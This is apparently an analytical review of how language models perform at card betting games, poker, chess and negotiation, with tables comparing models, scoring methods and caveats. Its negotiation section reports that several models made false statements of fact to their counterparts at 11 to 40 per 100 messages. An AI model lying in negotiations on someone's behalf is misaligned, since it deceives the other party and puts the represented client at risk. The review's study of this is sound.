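| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.32 | −2.53 | −3.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.29 | +0.59 | +0.96 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.21 | +0.63 | +1.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.03 | +0.77 | +1.29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.08 chips ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the easiest games and 0.83 chips ahead in the hardest, so a test that used only the easiest games would have missed nearly all the progress between these two generations.

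Some of this widening follows from how Shadarevian and colleagues defined difficulty, because they gave more weight to features that separated the models. But the gaps also widen when they sort the games by temporal contingency, a measure that doesn't use the models' results. Temporal contingency is how much the relative merits of the available actions depend on the unseen cards and on later play. When it is high, a rule of thumb such as betting on strong hands is less reliable. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the lowest-contingency third of the games and 5.0 in the highest-contingency third.

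Larger stakes also account for part of the difference. In the eight hardest games, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times the gap across all fifty games, but only 1.35 times with payoffs on a common scale.

### Where the stronger models gain

Longer reasoning probably helps. All four models that Shadarevian and colleagues ran at both low and high effort won more chips at high effort, though the smallest gain was 0.06 chips per game. Only the gain reported earlier for Gemini 3.1 Pro is hard to explain by chance, and it comes from three games.

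The researchers also tested how much a model gains from knowing its opponent's strategy. Three models wrote programs that specified what to do in every situation in 20 of the games. Other models then played against these programs, with or without the opponent's strategy in the prompt. Seeing the strategy improved results by 0.72 chips per game on the same deals, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.30.

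In five solved games, the researchers could compare each model's play with the best and worst possible replies to the program. On a scale where the worst reply scores 0 and the best scores 1, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 when it knew the program's strategy and 0.81 when it did not. (Luck can push a score slightly above 1.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 and 0.71. Both models could find an almost perfect reply when they knew the strategy, but they did worse when they had to guess what the program would do. Llama scored 0.53 either way, so it struggled to find a good reply even when it knew the strategy.

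One of the easiest games shows how a wrong guess about the opponent can hurt a strong player. It uses a jack, a queen and a king, and both players know who holds the queen. At equilibrium, the other player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack nine times in thirteen, which leaves the queen's holder equally well off calling or folding. GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both worked this out. GPT-6 Astra then bluffed against Llama, which always calls with the queen, and lost six chips per bluff. GPT-5.4 folded the queen, which happened to be right because almost none of the other models bluffed. GPT-6 Astra's strength in this game was −0.95, although it understood the theory better than most of the other models.

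Reasoning about opponents did not generally help models win in the tournament. Shadarevian and colleagues had another language model score the written reasoning behind 9,778 moves, from 0 to 3, on how fully it considered the player's own hand, future turns and the opponent. In the one-third of games where private cards mattered most, each extra point for reasoning about the hand was associated with 1.15 more chips than in the other games. The corresponding figure for planning ahead was 0.93 in the games with the highest temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent had no such association with winning, even in games where the best action depended heavily on who the opponent was.

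These are correlations. The models also did not know whom they were playing, and they met each opponent for a single deal with no memory of earlier deals. A model that is good at learning an opponent's habits would have had almost no chance to use that skill.

### Does the ranking hold in other games?

Shadarevian and colleagues predicted how ten models would do in ten newly generated betting games before anyone played them. The rank correlation between the predictions and the results was 0.96, where 1 means identical order. In ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83.

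They then built six quite different games: three card games, a board game in which players see only part of the board, a repeated market and a contract negotiation. The correlation with the original ranking ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for individual games and was 0.95 for all six together.

This could simply mean that better models are better at everything. To check, the researchers used LMArena, a general leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. LMArena scores had a correlation of 0.72 with results in the six games. After the researchers controlled for LMArena scores, the betting games still predicted models' results well, with a partial correlation of 0.90. But with only ten models, the interval around that figure runs from 0.34 to 1.00.

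A high rank correlation is also easier to get when the field includes models as far apart as Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-6 Astra. The correlation is weaker evidence about the order of the top models, whose rankings varied from game to game. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game but between sixth and eighth in the three card games.

Models that ranked higher in the betting games tended to earn more for themselves in the negotiation, with a correlation of 0.82. Their ranking correlated less strongly, at 0.54, with the total value the two sides created. With one exception, only the five weaker models accepted deals worth less to them than walking away.

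### Poker against a near-perfect program

A test using full poker compares a longer span of model generations with a strong outside standard. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against their company's program, which closely approximates equilibrium play. They measured results in big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets).

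| Player | Big blinds per 100 hands |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −136.2 |
| Folding every hand | −64.6 |
| GPT-4o | −61 to −65 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −57.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high effort | −17.8 |
| GPT-5.3, extra high effort | −16.0 |

A player who folds every hand loses half a big blind in one seat and at most one in the other, which averages to at most 75 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4 lost more than twice as much as it would have by always folding, and GPT-4o lost about as much as a player who always folds. GPT-5.3 lost just over a tenth as much as GPT-4.

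GPT-5.4 at extra high effort lost 118 fewer big blinds than GPT-4. With reasoning turned off, it still lost 79 fewer, so reasoning at length accounts for about a third of the improvement. That share could be larger if training for reasoning also helps the model when it answers directly.

The newest models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 finished slightly behind GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly behind Gemini 3 Pro, but both differences are within the noise. Breaking even is the best result a model can expect here too, because the program plays close to equilibrium, and even the best models fall far short of it. Slumbot, which won the last annual computer poker competition, in 2018, lost to the same company's program by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands in 2022. The best language models now do about as well as Slumbot did, unless the company has improved its program since.

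Part of the improvement since GPT-4 comes from reading the cards correctly. GPT-4 sometimes mistook its own hand, and once read a board with three fives as five of a kind. GPT-5.3 confused suited and unsuited cards in about 2% of hands. Provost and colleagues think such errors explain some of the remaining gap to their program. They did not measure how much of the improvement came from fewer misreadings, so it cannot be attributed entirely to better judgment.

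The test probably also overstates the models' skill, because the program does not adapt to its opponents. When the other player opened with a bet, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. A good human player who noticed this could fold whenever GPT-5.3 reraised.

All the results in the table are adjusted for luck. The adjustment estimates how much the cards and the program's random choices favored the model, then subtracts that amount. It cuts the standard deviation to about a third, which improves precision as much as playing roughly ten times as many hands. Without it, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have appeared to beat the program by 29 and 21 big blinds per 100 hands, respectively.

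If luck can hide a clear loss over 5,000 hands, the winner of a short tournament may not be the best player. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and the contest site Kaggle added the same form of poker to their Game Arena, along with the deception game Werewolf. They opened with a streamed knockout among eight models. Kelly announced it on the first day, before any results, and said that a full ranking would follow the final. When Game Arena began with chess, the knockout was only an exhibition, and the official ranking came from more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, as Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* explains. Poker needs this repetition even more than chess does, because luck has more effect on the results.

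### The comparison with professionals

None of these tests put models against human professionals. Provost and colleagues say strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, but that figure does not come from games against their program, so it cannot be compared with the models' losses.

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations with 20 that the researchers prepared in the style of an expert. GPT-4.1-mini graded both sets from 0 to 2, and the expert-style explanations got full marks. For getting the facts of the hand right in limit Texas hold'em, o4-mini scored 1.65 and the small open model Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.30. These grades measure how closely a model's explanation resembles an expert's. No professionals played in the study, so the grades don't show how well a model would do against one.

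GPT-4o's reasoning treated a king and a ten as a weak hand to fold, although it would win about 60% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B correctly reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised. Duan and colleagues had found the same mismatch between plan and move in GPT-4. Lin and colleagues still found it in the stronger models they tested, though less often.

Lin and colleagues also had the models play 100 games against each of several older poker programs. In limit hold'em, o4-mini lost 117 chips to the program closest to equilibrium play, and GPT-4o lost 167. o4-mini also lost 105 chips to a second program but won 111 from a third. Because a model could win or lose 99 chips in a single game, 100 games are too few to rank the models reliably.

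Training a model on about 5,000 expert-style examples and then with reinforcement learning made its explanations more fluent, but it became competitive only when it could call a poker solver. A model with a solver can therefore be a good poker adviser, but its results measure the solver's strategy more than the model's own.

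## Legal moves and good moves in chess

Provost and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement in poker came from models misreading their cards less often. In chess, researchers can measure this kind of error separately from the quality of play. Software can check whether a move is legal, and an engine such as Stockfish, which plays far better than any person, can estimate how much worse each legal move is than the best one.

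### Finishing a game

In LLM CHESS, Kolasani and colleagues had each model play 30 games as Black against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. On each turn, a model could ask for the board, ask for the list of legal moves, or make a move. It lost if it gave three invalid replies in a row or used up ten exchanges without moving. A game was a draw if it reached 100 moves by each side. The table shows averages for 29 non-reasoning and 15 reasoning models.

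| How the games ended | Non-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Win by checkmate | 0.7% | 45.4% |
| Draw | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| Loss by checkmate | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Loss through instruction errors | 71.9% | 24.4% |

These averages leave out 35 models that lost every game because of instruction errors, including four versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a larger set of 76 models, 62% of instruction errors were replies that the software could not read as any of the three actions, and 38% were illegal moves.

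OpenAI's models improved first at following the rules and only later at playing well. GPT-3.5 Turbo never finished a game. GPT-4o made no instruction errors, but it won only one of its 30 games and drew 90% of them, nearly always by reaching the move limit. That win rate is low even compared with random play. Saplin, one of the test's designers, found that White wins about one game in ten when two random players meet. At medium effort, o3 won all 30 of its games.

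Some models were much better at finding good moves than their scores suggested, because they had trouble following the game protocol. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9 out of 100 against the random player (with a draw counting as half a win) and completed only 74% of its games. When Kolasani and colleagues had it propose moves to a GPT-4.1 model that was better at following the protocol, every game reached a proper end and the score rose to 78.9. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 32.3 to 62.9 in the same arrangement.

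Kolasani and colleagues also used Stockfish to grade individual moves. They defined a blunder as a move that cuts the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini, a chat model, blundered on 31.3% of its moves and found the engine's first choice on 4.1%. At low effort, o4-mini blundered on 11.2% and found the first choice on 10.8%. At medium effort, it blundered on 4.2% and found the first choice on 19.5%. Each model was graded on positions from its own games, so the comparison is not exact, but differences in the positions are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Reasoning models were better at both following the protocol and choosing moves.

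Listing the game's earlier moves in the prompt cut o4-mini's blunder rate at low effort from 11.2% to 1.6%, a bigger drop than raising the effort to medium produced.

Beating a random player takes little skill, so Kolasani and colleagues matched the stronger models against an engine set to known chess.com ratings. The best model in these games, o3 at low effort, was rated 758. The average chess.com player is rated 611, and the world's best is above 2,800. But o3's rating doesn't match its results at each setting well. A player rated 758 should score about 94% against the weakest setting and about half against the setting rated 750, but o3 scored 82% and 72%. Against a setting rated 1,375, it scored 3%. Replies that took too long counted as losses, which may explain some of its defeats by the weakest opponents.

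### Splitting the improvement

A model in LLM CHESS can ask for a list of legal moves, which makes the rules easier to follow. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, offered no such help. They gave each model a position in a standard one-line code and asked for the best move. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

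- Openings that appear at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Scrambled positions, which arise when both sides make ten random moves from the start and which do not appear in the database.
- Random positions, with both kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed on random squares.

Stockfish scored each move by its centipawn loss. A loss under 10 means the move is about as good as the engine's own choice, and a loss well over 100 is a blunder. Pleiss and colleagues capped the loss at 1,000, which is ten pawns, and gave every illegal move the full 1,000 because they treated it as losing the game. The average loss therefore mixes legality with judgment:

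average loss = illegal share × 1,000 + legal share × average loss on legal moves

For GPT-3.5, the average loss was 808, and 74.7% of its moves were illegal. Illegal moves account for 747 of the 808. The other 61 come from the 25.3% of moves that were legal, so the average loss on a legal move was 61/0.253, or 241. The last column of the table comes from this calculation, which Pleiss and colleagues did not make.

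| | Average loss | Illegal moves | Loss per legal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 808 | 74.7% | 241 |
| GPT-4o | 540 | 41.5% | 215 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 463.5 | 33.8% | 190 |

Using the same formula, we can estimate that fewer illegal moves account for about 93% of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 at minimal effort. The average loss fell by 344, and the share of illegal moves fell by 40.9 percentage points. Replacing an illegal move with a legal one saves 1,000 minus whatever the legal move loses. The midpoint of the two models' average losses on legal moves is about 215, so each replacement saves about 785. Fewer illegal moves therefore account for 0.409 × 785, or 321, of the 344. The remaining 23 or so come from better legal moves.

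That figure depends partly on the penalty. If the penalty for an illegal move were 500 instead of 1,000, legality would account for about 83%. The figure also understates the gains in judgment, because weaker models make most of their legal moves in easy positions. About 63% of GPT-3.5's legal moves were in openings, compared with 46% of GPT-5's, and even a careless opening move rarely loses much. Comparing the models within each kind of position removes most of this bias. Each cell in the next table gives the share of legal moves, then the average loss on those moves. Pleiss and colleagues took these figures from a second notation in each reply, so the figures differ slightly from the averages above.

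| | Openings | Scrambled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 37.2%, 54 | 17.6%, 394 | 4.2%, 749 |
| GPT-4o | 85.6%, 36 | 72.0%, 325 | 32.4%, 535 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 97.0%, 26 | 79.0%, 292 | 35.0%, 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate effort | 100%, 9 | 100%, 70 | 87.6%, 186 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 at minimal effort, the loss per legal move fell by about half in openings and by more than a quarter in the other positions, compared with only a fifth when all positions are pooled. The increase in legal moves still accounts for about 91% of the total improvement when each kind of position is analyzed separately. Some bias probably remains, because a weak model may also be more likely to find legal moves in the easier positions of each kind.

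The results on chess puzzles are very different. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), GPT-4 solved 19.5% of 1,000 puzzles and made an illegal move in 18.3%, while GPT-4o solved 50.1% and made an illegal move in 12.7%. Among the puzzles without an illegal move, the success rate rose from 24% to 57%. Split in the same way, about 93% of the overall improvement came from better moves and 7% from legality. In a copy of the table posted as *Each LLM is given the same 1000 chess puzzles to solve*, GPT-3.5 solved 2.3% and made an illegal move in 68.3%. Legality accounts for a little under half of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

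The scoring explains much of the disagreement. In a puzzle, bad legal moves and illegal moves both score zero, so a model that replaces illegal moves with bad legal ones doesn't improve its score. Under Pleiss and colleagues' scoring, an illegal move counts against a model about five times as much as GPT-5's average legal move. The puzzle result is probably more relevant to a user who wants suggested moves and would notice an illegal one. The penalty of 1,000 is more realistic for an agent that plays on its own and forfeits when it breaks a rule.

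### What longer reasoning adds

The three models in the first table answered with little or no reasoning. When Pleiss and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate, its average loss fell by 72%. The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-5 at minimal effort was only 14%.

The gain also divided differently, with about 55% coming from legality and 45% from better moves when split as before, within each kind of position. In scrambled positions, illegal moves disappeared and the loss on legal moves fell from 292 to 70. Most of the improvement in judgment in this experiment therefore came with longer reasoning, and very little with newer models answering quickly.

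A large gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions remained. At moderate effort, GPT-5 lost 11.7 centipawns per move in openings and 298.8 in random positions, the latter being about the value of a bishop or knight on every move. Recent models from other developers, tested at their lowest reasoning settings, also did worse in random positions. Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2% of openings and 51.6% of random positions, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2.2% and 72.0%. Part of Claude's 72.0% came from replies in the wrong format. In 40% of the random positions, it started reasoning in plain text, against instructions, and hit a length limit. Without those replies, 54.3% of its moves were illegal.

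### Memory or difficulty

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models rely largely on memorized patterns. Their main evidence is how often the models' moves are legal. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should play more slowly in strange positions but not make more illegal moves. They cite an experiment in which both experts and novices made errors less than 1% of the time on a simple check-detection task, even in an unfamiliar notation. They also calculate that 1,000 tokens of reasoning cut GPT-5's loss by 22.5% in openings but only 3.8% in random positions, and suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it already knows.

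The rival explanation is that random positions are harder. The player to move is in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of openings. A player in check may only make a move that ends the check, so a model that doesn't account for the check will almost always choose an illegal move. Positions with a check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in random positions, depending on the model. At moderate effort, GPT-5 made an illegal move in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of the others.

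Even in positions without a check, GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% in scrambled positions to 51.7% in random ones, so check does not fully explain the increase. GPT-5's illegal moves at moderate effort, however, come mostly from overlooking checks, which is a narrower fault than being unable to apply the rules.

The quality of legal moves is harder to interpret. GPT-5's loss at minimal effort was about 16 times higher in random positions than in openings. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned only by playing itself, had a similar gap, with an average loss 14 times higher in its worst class of positions (53.7) than in its best (3.9). Leela's training games started from the normal opening position, so random boards were unfamiliar to it as well, and its results cannot separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. No people attempted the same positions.

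Longer reasoning helped GPT-5 even in random positions, where it had no known positions to retrieve. It cut the average loss by 65% and the loss on legal moves from 537 to 186. At minimal effort, GPT-5's legal moves in these positions had been no better than random ones. This improvement counts against the strongest version of the memorization argument, because reasoning that only helped the model retrieve known positions should have helped little here. The gain per token was low partly because GPT-5 reasoned for much longer on random positions, using about 17,000 tokens on each, compared with 3,400 on an opening.

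Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses new positions that could plausibly occur in a game. Each game starts with six random moves by each side, and Stockfish then plays on at a randomly chosen strength. Epoch AI keeps positions with a single best move that the weakened engine missed, and drops most of those where the answer is an obvious capture. When Epoch AI released the test in December 2025, every model solved less than 40% of the 100 puzzles. Five people rated 1700 to 2400 each tried 20 of them and solved between 40% and 75%. Their sample was somewhat harder than the full set, so the best model was clearly behind most of these players. Several models that are much stronger at chess have come out since.

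### The chess skill of a 2023 model

One old model does not fit the pattern of steady progress. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version of GPT-3.5 that continues a text instead of chatting. Slatton (2023) estimated that it played at about 1800 Elo. It readily beat Stockfish at a level he estimated at 1700 and lost respectably at the next level, 2000. He had previously failed to get GPT-4 to play properly, even with long prompts and descriptions of the board, and it lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

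Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, connected the model to an online chess site and lost to it himself. He gave it the moves of the game so far in standard chess notation, under a heading that named two world-class players, and the model predicted the next move. It made at least a few thousand moves without an illegal one, including in positions that had never appeared online.

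Carlini's other tests suggest that the model was imitating game records more than playing to win. When White moved the king out on the second move, a well-known joke, the model moved its own king out too. That is one of the worst replies available, but people tend to play it in such games. Carlini also took positions from real games and constructed alternative histories in which absurd but legal moves led to the same board. The model did only half as well on these, though a player who looked only at the board would have done equally well. The model may have inferred that the players were weak and imitated weak play, or the strange moves may have made it lose track of the pieces.

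Training data probably explains part of this skill. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that the company trained GPT-4 on chess games in this notation, using only games by players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI has not confirmed that GPT-3.5 learned from the same games. If it did, the model learned to predict the moves of fairly strong players. Willison (2024) thought OpenAI's training data also explained why no other company's model had yet shown any talent for chess.

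GPT-4's training data included those games too, so data cannot be the whole explanation. Slatton blamed the training that turns a model into a chat assistant. But Willison describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight in which GPT-4o, a chat model, came close to the older model's level when the prompt gave three examples of positions with legal replies and had it repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next. Evidently GPT-4o still had much of the skill, but the usual chat prompt did not bring it out.

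Any comparison that starts with GPT-3.5 depends on which version was tested and how. The GPT-3.5 model that Pleiss and colleagues tested made illegal moves in three-quarters of positions, while the 2023 completion model that Carlini tested made none. The two models belong to the same generation but had different training and prompts. A trend line starting with Carlini's result would have suggested that OpenAI's models got worse at chess for the next two years.

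### Ratings in late 2026

One public leaderboard has tested both the old models and the newest ones. The models play each other and engines with known ratings on the chess site Lichess. Each prompt contains the position, a drawing of the board and the earlier moves. After an illegal move, a model gets one more try, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. The ratings below are from early December 2026.

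| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Moves legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −500 | −588 to −412 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 345 | 223 to 468 | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 378 | 258 to 498 | 97.2% |
| Random player | 400 | fixed | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 1072 | 882 to 1261 | 99.7% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 99.6% |
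| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 1963 | 1813 to 2112 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 99.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium effort | 2037 | 1923 to 2152 | 99.5% |

GPT-4 rates below a player that moves at random because it forfeits so many games. Among the newest models, the rate of illegal moves no longer distinguishes strong players from weak ones. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro made equally few illegal moves, yet their ratings are almost 900 points apart, so the difference must come from the quality of their moves.

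Google's models improved sharply from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 on this leaderboard, as Kelly also reported on Game Arena, and the newer models reached the level of a good club player. The leaderboard converts Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating to roughly 1825 on the scale that FIDE uses for tournament players. A Gemini 4 model has the highest rating, 2243, but it is based on only 13 games. All these ratings come from games against software, and people might be better at exploiting a model's weaknesses.

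OpenAI's models did not improve steadily, since GPT-5.5 rates far below GPT-5.2. Reasoning effort can also matter more than generation. Gemini 3 Pro rates 1963 at high effort and 623 at medium effort.

Google's models also lead other chess leaderboards, but their ratings differ widely. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top of a separate chess ranking, with a rating of 1869. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of another leaderboard written by Anthropic's Claude in July 2026, also puts Gemini 3.1 Pro first, but with a rating of 1149, which it describes as novice level. It attributes the low ratings to models losing track of the board. Its best evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%.

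The two benchmarks' results on legality are closer than they look. ChessBench multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games with no illegal move, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.81. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, 99.5% of moves are legal at the first try. At that rate, if a game takes 40 moves and errors are independent, about 82% of games (0.995^40) will have no illegal move, and almost one in five will have at least one. Multiplying 0.995^40 by 0.995 gives 0.81, which matches Gemini's ChessBench score.

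A model's rating depends heavily on how the leaderboard treats that one game in five. If the model gets a second try, it usually recovers. If it forfeits at once, as ChessBench's account implies, it cannot score above about 82% against anyone. Under the Elo formula, that limits its rating to about 260 points above its opponents', however well it plays in its other games. Against weak opponents, this limit alone would keep a strong player's rating low.

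Forfeits and a different rating scale cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the gap reverses for some models. GPT-5.5 rates 1119 on ChessBench, just behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, but between 378 and 523 on the Lichess-based leaderboard, depending on effort. The prompts or the reasoning settings must differ as well, but the ChessBench summary doesn't specify either. ChessBench's rating of 1149 is therefore weak evidence that the best models of 2026 are novices.

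ChessBench's rankings also suggest that models are limited by more than their ability to keep track of the board. GPT-5.4 had the best legality score but only the fourth-highest rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro made illegal moves more often but chose the most accurate moves and ranked first.

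## Negotiation between models and against people

Most negotiations are mixed-motive, meaning that the two sides' interests partly conflict and partly overlap. Each side has to work out from the conversation what the other wants, whereas chess players compete over a single result and don't need to talk. Negotiation is also harder to score than chess, because a model that gets a good price may still have missed a deal that was better for both sides.

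### One deal in numbers

Suppose a company is negotiating with a designer over the price of a website. If the talks fail, the designer can take another job that pays $4,000 for the same amount of work, and the company can hire an equally good designer for $7,000. These fallbacks are their BATNAs (best alternatives to a negotiated agreement). Each side's BATNA determines its reservation price, the worst price it should accept, which is $4,000 for the designer and $7,000 for the company. The prices in between form the bargaining zone. Its $3,000 width is the surplus, the value a deal creates beyond what the two sides would get by walking away. At a price of $6,000, the designer gets $2,000 of the surplus and the company gets $1,000.

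When price is the only issue, a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. Competing for a larger share is called claiming value. Now suppose having the site a month early is worth $2,500 to the company and costs the designer $1,000 in extra work. Agreeing on early delivery creates $1,500 of value and raises the total surplus to $4,500. At a price of $7,500, the designer's surplus is $2,500 and the company's is $2,000, so each does better than before. A pair that settled on $6,000 and normal delivery would have captured only two-thirds of the possible surplus.

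Tests of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations mostly found weaknesses. According to a review of this work in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), Davidson and colleagues (2024) found that models often accepted offers plainly worse than the alternatives and lost track of their goals. In NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games that Bianchi and colleagues published in 2024, the models' strategies varied little.

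### Business-school cases

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted cases from MBA negotiation courses. Each possible contract has a fixed payoff for each side, so software can score the deals. The researchers started with 326 chat models, of which 232 responded reliably. Given a case in which no deal could satisfy both sides, only 149 of these walked away in all six attempts. Of those, only 20 got through six negotiations over a job offer without mismatched terms, a broken rule or a deal worse than walking away. The researchers then dropped unstable models and near-duplicates and added some newer releases, for a final set of 13.

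This screening removed most of the models that struggled with the rules, so differences among the remaining 13 are better evidence about judgment than differences among unscreened models would be. It also shortened the period the comparison covers. The oldest OpenAI models in the final group date from April 2025, and the newest, GPT-5.2, came out eight months later.

Zhu and colleagues measured value creation by having each model negotiate the job offer with a copy of itself 20 times. The two sides had to settle the start date, division, city, salary, signing bonus and housing allowance within six rounds of messages. Up to a limit, the candidate values a dollar of signing bonus more than a dollar of salary, while a dollar of bonus costs the employer only slightly more. Moving money from salary to bonus therefore creates value, much as early delivery does in the website deal. Twenty-three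 pairs of business-school students negotiated the same case.

The table shows what share of the largest possible surplus each pair created on average, with and without a scaffold. The last column shows how often the model, without a scaffold, correctly calculated its own payoff from a finished deal. The figures in that column come from other cases, in which different models negotiated with each other.

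| | Joint value | Joint value with scaffold | Own payoff correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 | 94.6% |
| Grok 4 | 0.943 | 0.941 | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 | 100% |
| Students | 0.874 | – | – |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 83.0% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 0.780 | 0.860 | 95.8% |
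| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 12.0% |

Without a scaffold, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 created significantly more value than the students, while GPT-4.1 created significantly less. GPT-5.2 also created more value than the students, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It created slightly less than GPT-5, a gap that could be due to chance. Newer models did not always do better than older ones from other developers. Claude Opus 4.5 came out after GPT-5 but did worse than the students.

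### Arithmetic and planning

Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, joint value rose by 0.155 and the share of correctly calculated payoffs rose from 5.4% to 99.6%. It would be natural to conclude that GPT-5 finds better deals because it can add up what they are worth. But o4-mini came out in the same month as GPT-4.1 and got its payoff right 95.8% of the time, yet it created slightly less value than GPT-4.1. From o4-mini to GPT-5, joint value rose by 0.18 with almost no change in accuracy. (GPT-5 is also a larger model, which may account for some of that.)

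A model can also do well without exact arithmetic. With the scaffold, Grok 3 created as much value as GPT-5, even though it got its own payoff right in only 14.7% of deals.

Rough arithmetic may still matter. An answer off by a dollar counted as wrong, and GPT-4.1 could probably estimate what its deals were worth, because 97.8% of them were at least as good as walking away.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the side that calculated more accurately took a larger share of the surplus in 3,270 deals. They found no difference (estimated at 0.04 percentage points, p = 0.96). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysis adjusts for which models were negotiating. It can show whether GPT-4.1 does better in the deals where it calculates correctly, but not whether GPT-5 benefits from calculating correctly nearly every time. The analysis also covers only how the surplus was divided,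 not how large it was.

The scaffold's effect suggests a better explanation, which is that weaker negotiators can keep notes and plan but need to be told to. Before each message, the scaffold had the model privately summarize the offers so far and the other side's likely priorities, and then write a plan. This raised the joint value of Grok 3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 by about 0.1 each. It changed the scores of the four best models by less than 0.02, partly because they were already close to the maximum. With the scaffold, the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 shrank by about half, from 0.155 to 0.075. Better arithmetic does not explain the improvement, because the scaffold left most models' accuracy unchanged or made it worse.

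### GPT-5 against students

Students also negotiated with GPT-5 in two cases. In the first, which 89 students completed in class, GPT-5 was buying a property from the student and price was the only issue. Eighty-two sessions ended in a deal. In a sample of 68 deals, balanced by who spoke first and whether GPT-5 had the scaffold, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the $200,000 surplus. Its share was 58.1% without the scaffold and 62.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

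GPT-5 was always the buyer, and no students negotiated this case with each other, so part of its advantage could have come from its role. However, it also took 63.1% of the surplus, the largest share among 13 models, in a price negotiation between models in which every model played both roles. Its successor, GPT-5.2, took 51.0%, slightly less than the 52.0% taken by the older GPT-4.1.

The other case was a take-home assignment about a job offer with seven issues. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 used the scaffold. In a balanced sample of 40 deals, the students took 53.8% of the surplus. The difference from an even split was not significant, but the 95% interval is wide (44.5% to 62.9%), so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 and the students were equally good.

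The students were mostly inexperienced. Of the 64 in the property case who described their experience, one had negotiated professionally and three negotiated frequently. GPT-5 can evidently compete with people who have just finished a negotiation course, but these results don't show how it would do against someone who negotiates mergers or union contracts for a living. The cases also leave out much of what such experts do. An expert may spend weeks finding out what the other side needs, improve a BATNA before the talks begin, or bring in an issue that nobody had listed. Zhu and colleagues fixed the issues, the payoffs and the number of rounds in advance.

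Some of the models lied often. Another language model compared each message with the negotiators' private instructions and counted false statements of fact. GPT-4.1 told 33 lies per 100 messages, GPT-5 told 23 and GPT-5.2 told 34. The rate rose from 19 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 40 for Gemini 3 Pro, and fell from 16 for Grok 3 to 11 for Grok 4. Lying is a disposition rather than a skill, and its rate showed no common trend across generations. Telling 30 more lies per 100 messages than the other side was associated with only about one extra percentage point of the surplus, so dishonesty can explain little of GPT-5's advantage. A real client could lose far more than that if the other side discovered a false statement.

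### Equal totals from different strategies

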